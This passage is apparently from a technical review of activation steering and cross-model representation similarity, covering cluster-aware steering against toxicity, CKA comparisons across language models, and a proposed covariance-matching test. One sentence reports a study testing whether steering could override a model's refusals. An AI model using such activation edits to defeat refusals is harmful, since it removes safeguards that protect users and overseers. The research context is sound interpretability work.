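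T(h) = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀).

This reduces to h + Δμ only if A is the identity matrix, which requires the two covariances to be equal because A must satisfy AΣ₀A = Σ₁. In network A they are equal, so adding Δμ moves one cloud exactly onto the other. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, Δμ is zero, so adding it does nothing, while the optimal map multiplies every value by 3.

Even the optimal Gaussian map can be wrong if a cloud consists of separate clusters. A variance of 9 could come from one wide cloud or from two equally common clusters centred at −2.83 and 2.83, each with a variance of 1. The Gaussian map multiplies values by 3 in both cases. With two clusters, a starting value near zero would stay near zero, where few activations with the concept lie.

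Abdullaev and colleagues designed a steering method for such cases. It divides the activations for each label into clusters and matches the two sets of clusters in the way that requires the least overall movement. Each pair of matched clusters has its own mean difference. When the model processes new text, the method moves each activation by a weighted average of these differences, giving more weight to those from the nearest clusters. The method assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances, so it shifts activations without stretching them.

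They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and compared it with Linear-AcT, which fits a single linear map plus an offset from one set of activations to the other. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a classifier labeled toxic.

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | Cluster-aware steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
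| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

When a language model judged the outputs, measured toxicity was higher overall, but the methods ranked in the same order. The improvement over Linear-AcT was small in Gemma, at 0.14 percentage points, and larger in Llama and Qwen. It also came with a modest loss in general performance. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, was 9.2 without steering, 9.3 with Linear-AcT and 9.9 with cluster-aware steering. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.0% without steering to 51.8% with Linear-AcT and 50.7% with cluster-aware steering. Abdullaev and colleagues describe general performance as preserved, which is roughly right for Llama and Qwen but overstated for Gemma.

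These gains come from the positions of the clusters, not from their covariances. Clusters that are far apart also increase the covariance of the whole cloud, but that covariance matrix cannot show that the cloud has separate parts.

Abdullaev and colleagues also tested covariance more directly, by giving each cluster its own variance along every coordinate and using the corresponding optimal map. In a test of whether steering could override a model's refusals, this worked less well than assuming equal covariances, whether they used one cluster or five. They suggest they had too few examples to estimate the variances. That explanation is plausible for five clusters but less so for one, because several hundred examples are enough to estimate a coordinate's standard deviation to within about 5%.

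Two other explanations seem at least as likely. One is that the map uses a separate variance for each coordinate, which ties it to the network's arbitrary axes. The other is that the researchers estimated the clusters from activations at the last token of each prompt but steered other tokens too. Activations at those tokens may be far from the last-token mean, and a map that stretches deviations from the mean changes the most distant activations most, whereas adding a fixed vector moves all activations equally. The result is from one model and one task and does not rule out a benefit from full covariance matrices, but it shows that matching the spread of the target activations more closely, at least coordinate by coordinate, need not make steering more effective.

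## Whether networks share the variation within a concept

The evidence that covariance carries information about a concept comes from experiments inside single networks, so it doesn't show that two networks share that covariance. They may match in where a concept's examples lie on average but differ in how the examples vary around that average.

### Why the spread could differ between networks

Suppose an image classifier uses a 10 × 192 matrix to compute ten category scores from the 192 numbers in its last hidden layer. At least 182 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the scores. A category's activations can be spread widely or narrowly along those directions without changing any answer, so the training objective does not push two networks towards the same spread there.

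Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured this freedom in ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. As in RSA, they computed a table of dissimilarities for each network, using 1,000 test images from ten categories, and squared the correlation between each pair of tables. In the final layer, this score averaged 0.88 for tables of category averages but only 0.44 for tables of individual images. Averages of random groups of images agreed less well than category averages, so averaging alone does not explain the gap. Agreement on individual images was highest early in training and fell as accuracy rose.

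The size of the gap depends on the measure and the network. With Euclidean distances, the scores were 0.95 and 0.74. In AlexNet, a larger classifier, agreement on individual images was at least 0.62 in every layer.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that CKA within single image categories was about the same as CKA on all images. This is compatible with the results of Mehrer and colleagues, who found that agreement within categories fell with depth about as much as agreement over the whole table. The gap they found is between individual images and category averages, and neither CKA score isolates that gap.

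Language models may have less freedom than image classifiers in how they represent the variation within a concept. A model that predicts the next word has to distinguish one true statement from another, because different words are likely to follow each. Much of the variation within a concept therefore affects the model's output, which is a reason to expect language models to share more of it.

### The same word in a hundred contexts

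Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, come closest to measuring this in language models. They compared 23 base models (models without further training as assistants) from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. Their concepts are words, not properties that a statement has or lacks. For each of 40 words, from "belief" and "hope" to "folder" and "carpet", they took 100 Wikipedia passages containing the word and recorded the activation at that word, which gives each word a cloud of 100 activations in each model.

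For each word, a version of CKA corrected for sampling bias measured how similarly two models arrange the 100 contexts. CKA also measured how similarly the models arrange about 300 words placed in the same sentence. In both comparisons, it stayed above 0.7 in most layers for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the output. Pairs from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, also agreed well.

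These scores are far above the 0.05 to 0.11 for models from different families in the smaller comparison described earlier. This may be because a few dominant coordinates vary less when every activation comes from the same word or the same place in a sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates vary with position and punctuation.

If two models have equal tables of dot products for a word's contexts, the word's clouds in the two models differ only by a rotation or reflection, as explained earlier, so they have the same variances along their principal axes.

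However, CKA is computed separately for each word, so each word could need a different rotation to align the networks. Networks A and C could have a CKA of 1 for every word, even though no single rotation or reflection matches both their means and their spreads.

Two networks can also have a CKA of 0.7 even if their covariances are quite different, because a single shared direction with high variance can produce most of the score. That direction could come from the topic of the passage or the word's position in it.

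### How a change of context moves a word

Hu and colleagues also measured how the activations for about 1,000 words change with context. They placed each word in a neutral sentence that begins "Thinking of the following concept". Five other sentences directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or related general knowledge. A word's shift is its activation in one of these five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one.

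After the shifts were scaled to length 1, their leading principal component explained only 7% to 15% of their variance in four models at three depths. Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector describes what a change of context does.

This conclusion is too strong, because principal components describe variation around the average shift and leave out the average itself. The mean squared angle between a word's shift and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians. A typical shift was therefore about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. At those angles, the average direction accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of a shift's squared length, and the rest is spread over many directions.

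The differences between words are partly systematic. More concrete words tended to shift in directions closer to the average, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move shorter distances (−0.22 to −0.32). These relationships appeared in all four models at all three depths, but even the strongest explains only about 17% of the variation in ranks. Concreteness had no consistent relationship with the distance a word moved.

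To test whether models share this structure, Hu and colleagues used shifts in Qwen2.5 7B to predict shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They set aside a fifth of the words. For each of these, they computed the cosine sⱼ between its shift and the shift of every remaining word j in Qwen. They then used those cosines to weight the remaining words' shifts φⱼ in the target model:

predicted shift = Σⱼ sⱼφⱼ / Σⱼ|sⱼ|.

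This works without a map because only the weights come from Qwen. The predictions were better than chance both for which words moved furthest and for how each word's direction differed from the average. With shuffled weights, both scores were close to zero. The result shows that models share some of the differences between words' shifts, but it does not directly compare how far one word's activations spread across many contexts.

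The shifts in more capable models tended to be more similar to those in the reference model, Qwen2.5 32B. Across 16 models, Hu and colleagues found that CKA with the reference model had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score, but only 0.31 with number of parameters. They note that better training data could explain the link with capability. The difference between the two correlations is also uncertain, because with 16 models the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.46 to 0.92 for MMLU score and −0.22 to 0.70 for number of parameters. Five of the 16 models belong to the same family as the reference model.

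As a control to test whether coherent text matters, Hu and colleagues pooled the words of their template sentences, reassigned them to positions at random, and again compared how models arrange the roughly 300 words. The models agreed much less than they did on real sentences at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Models therefore do not agree merely because they process the same words.

This control covers only relations between words. A similar control for the clouds of a single word would scramble the rest of each Wikipedia passage. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement above 0.7 comes from the meaning of the passages and how much from which words are nearby.

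### Clusters within and across model families

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement between models from different families. The researchers used an algorithm to group tokens with similar activations, instead of starting from labelled examples. For each model and layer, they compressed the activations of 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions with a nonlinear method, looked for dense clusters, and gave each token a degree of membership in each cluster. They scored the agreement between two models by comparing which pairs of tokens had similar memberships in each, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

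Qwen3 models of different sizes agreed strongly at similar relative depths. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B agreed much less, although layers at similar depths still matched somewhat better than others. This was the only pair from different families, and the comparison used 1,024 tokens that could be matched across the models' different tokenizers.

Specht and colleagues give no shuffled baseline for the comparisons between models, so the score is hard to interpret. In a typical layer, about 55% of tokens belonged to no cluster. The formula counts two unclustered tokens as perfectly similar, and a clustered and an unclustered token as half similar. If two models each left out 55% of tokens at random and sorted the rest into many small, unrelated clusters, the score would be about 0.63. A moderately high score could therefore be close to chance.

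The result does not necessarily conflict with the high CKA that Hu and colleagues found. Many of the clusters are groups such as month names or prepositions, and another language model classified 45% of Llama's clusters and 53% of Qwen's as purely syntactic. The score therefore mostly reflects how models separate kinds of token, not how examples vary within one kind. Two models could represent the same uses of "carpet" as similar but still group tokens differently. Clustering can also exaggerate small differences, because a slight change in density can split one cluster into two.

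### When the choice of matrix reverses the answer

The conclusion can also depend on which matrices a researcher compares. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, built image networks to predict recordings from two areas of a macaque's visual cortex, V1 and V4. For each area, they built one model on Inception-v3 and another on ResNet-50, both image classifiers, and the two architectures predicted the recordings about equally well.

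For each image, they computed a matrix describing which pixel changes could be detected from the predicted responses. Every matrix was in pixel coordinates, so they could compare the models by Bures distance without a map between them. They defined the matrix in two ways. The first, Fisher information, measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the image. The second, their multi-scale version, adds increasing amounts of noise to the image and combines the sensitivities at all noise levels, so it also reflects larger differences between images.

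With the multi-scale matrices, the Inception and ResNet models of the same brain area were closer to each other than models of different areas that shared an architecture. Fisher information reversed this order. A measure based only on the angles between the leading directions gave the same two results, so differences in the sizes of the matrices do not explain the reversal.

Azeglio and colleagues attribute it to changes that rarely occur in natural photographs. The recordings constrain the models poorly in those directions, and Fisher information is sensitive to them. The models' design may also contribute, because the V1 and V4 models of each architecture use the same frozen features and their sensitivities to pixels therefore pass through the same weights.

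These matrices do not describe the spread of a concept's examples, but comparing concept covariances involves similar choices. The ordinary Bures distance depends mostly on high-variance directions, while whitening first gives low-variance directions equal weight. Two networks could appear to share a concept's covariance by one measure but not the other.

### A direct test

A direct test would carry one network's covariance into the other's coordinates and measure the remaining difference. For truthfulness, it could work as follows:

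1. Run neutral text through both networks, subtract each network's mean activation, and fit a rotation Q from A to B.
2. Compute the covariance of true statements in each network, Σ_A and Σ_B, using statements left out of the fit. Do the same for false statements.
3. Carry A's covariance into B. The rotation turns each deviation h − μ into Q(h − μ), so Σ_A becomes QΣ_AQᵀ.
4. Measure the Bures distance between QΣ_AQᵀ and Σ_B for each label.

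If there are too few statements to compare the clouds at full width, the researcher can choose a smaller set of directions from B's neutral activations and project both clouds onto those directions after the rotation. Choosing directions separately in each network could hide a real difference, as the earlier example with A and C showed.

Least squares is a poor map here because it shrinks whatever it cannot fully predict. If a coordinate in A has a correlation of 0.7 with its counterpart in B, its variance after mapping is only 0.49 of what it should be, even if the two clouds have the same shape. When the networks differ by a stretch, the CCA map described earlier is better. It makes the two covariances on neutral text equal, so the remaining distance reflects how the concept's examples differ from neutral text.

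The Bures distance combines differences in size and orientation. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023) separates them by dividing each covariance by its trace before computing the distance. The squared distance then equals 2(1 − s), where

s = tr (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) / √(tr Σ_A · tr Σ_B)

is a similarity between 0 and 1, and Σ_A now stands for the carried covariance.

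This similarity needs several baselines:

| Compare B's covariance for true statements with | Purpose |
|---|---|
| B's covariance for a separate half of the true statements | The similarity expected if the networks agree perfectly |
| A's covariance after a random rotation | The similarity expected if the clouds' orientations are unrelated |
| A's carried covariance for another concept or for neutral text | The similarity expected from the general shape of the activations |

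The comparison with other concepts matters most. A few directions have high variance on almost any text, so A's carried covariance for truthfulness might resemble B's covariance for sentiment as closely as it resembles B's covariance for truthfulness. That would show that the networks' activations have a similar overall shape, but not that they share anything specific to truthfulness. As with the split halves described earlier, all the samples should be the same size, and A's should contain different statements from B's.

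In the running example, a correct map from A to B gives s = 1. If the map fitted on neutral text between A and C leaves every vector unchanged, then s = 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47. Randomly rotating A's cloud would give 0.76 on average, so the clouds in A and C match less well than randomly oriented clouds typically would. Without this baseline, a researcher might mistake a score of 0.76 for evidence of substantial sharing.

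Even a good match between Σ_A and Σ_B could come from the statements rather than from how the networks represent truth. If the true statements vary widely in length, for example, both networks' activations may spread out along the direction that represents length. The part of the covariance specific to the concept is the difference between the labels, D = Σ₁ − Σ₀. A researcher can carry D_A into network B's space in the same way, as QD_AQᵀ, and compute the cosine between its entries and those of D_B. The Bures distance does not apply here because D can have negative eigenvalues. To estimate the cosine expected by chance, the researcher can subtract each label's mean, shuffle the labels in the same way for both networks, and repeat the calculation. If the cosine for the real labels is well above the shuffled values, the networks share a difference in spread between true and false statements.

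### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on the activations of labelled concepts. Ponde and colleagues measured differences in covariance within each of two language models but did not map one model into the other. Duong and colleagues compared covariances between networks but fitted the rotation to the same clouds they were comparing, which can hide part of a difference. The low-bias estimator from Pospisil and colleagues compares average responses and treats the variation around them as noise, so it does not solve the sampling problem.

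The closest precedent, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024), compares the covariances of weights in image classifiers trained on different datasets. In each layer, every neuron has a vector of weights that it applies to the activations from the layer before. Guth and Ménard fitted a rotation between two networks' activations and used it to bring the weights into the same coordinates. After removing variance small enough to be sampling noise, they used the similarity s to compare the covariances of the weight vectors. They then rescaled s so that a random rotation would score 0 and a fresh sample from the same covariance would score 1.

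Networks trained on different sets of natural photographs had similar weight covariances over a range of layers, though the similarity faded with depth. Guth and Ménard also trained networks on images with random labels. Two such networks resembled each other in the earlier layers even when their random labels differed, but their similarity to a network trained on the true labels was only about 0.2. The method can therefore detect both shared and different covariances in real networks. It does not show whether a concept's activations would give the same result, because their covariance depends on the chosen examples as well as on the weights.
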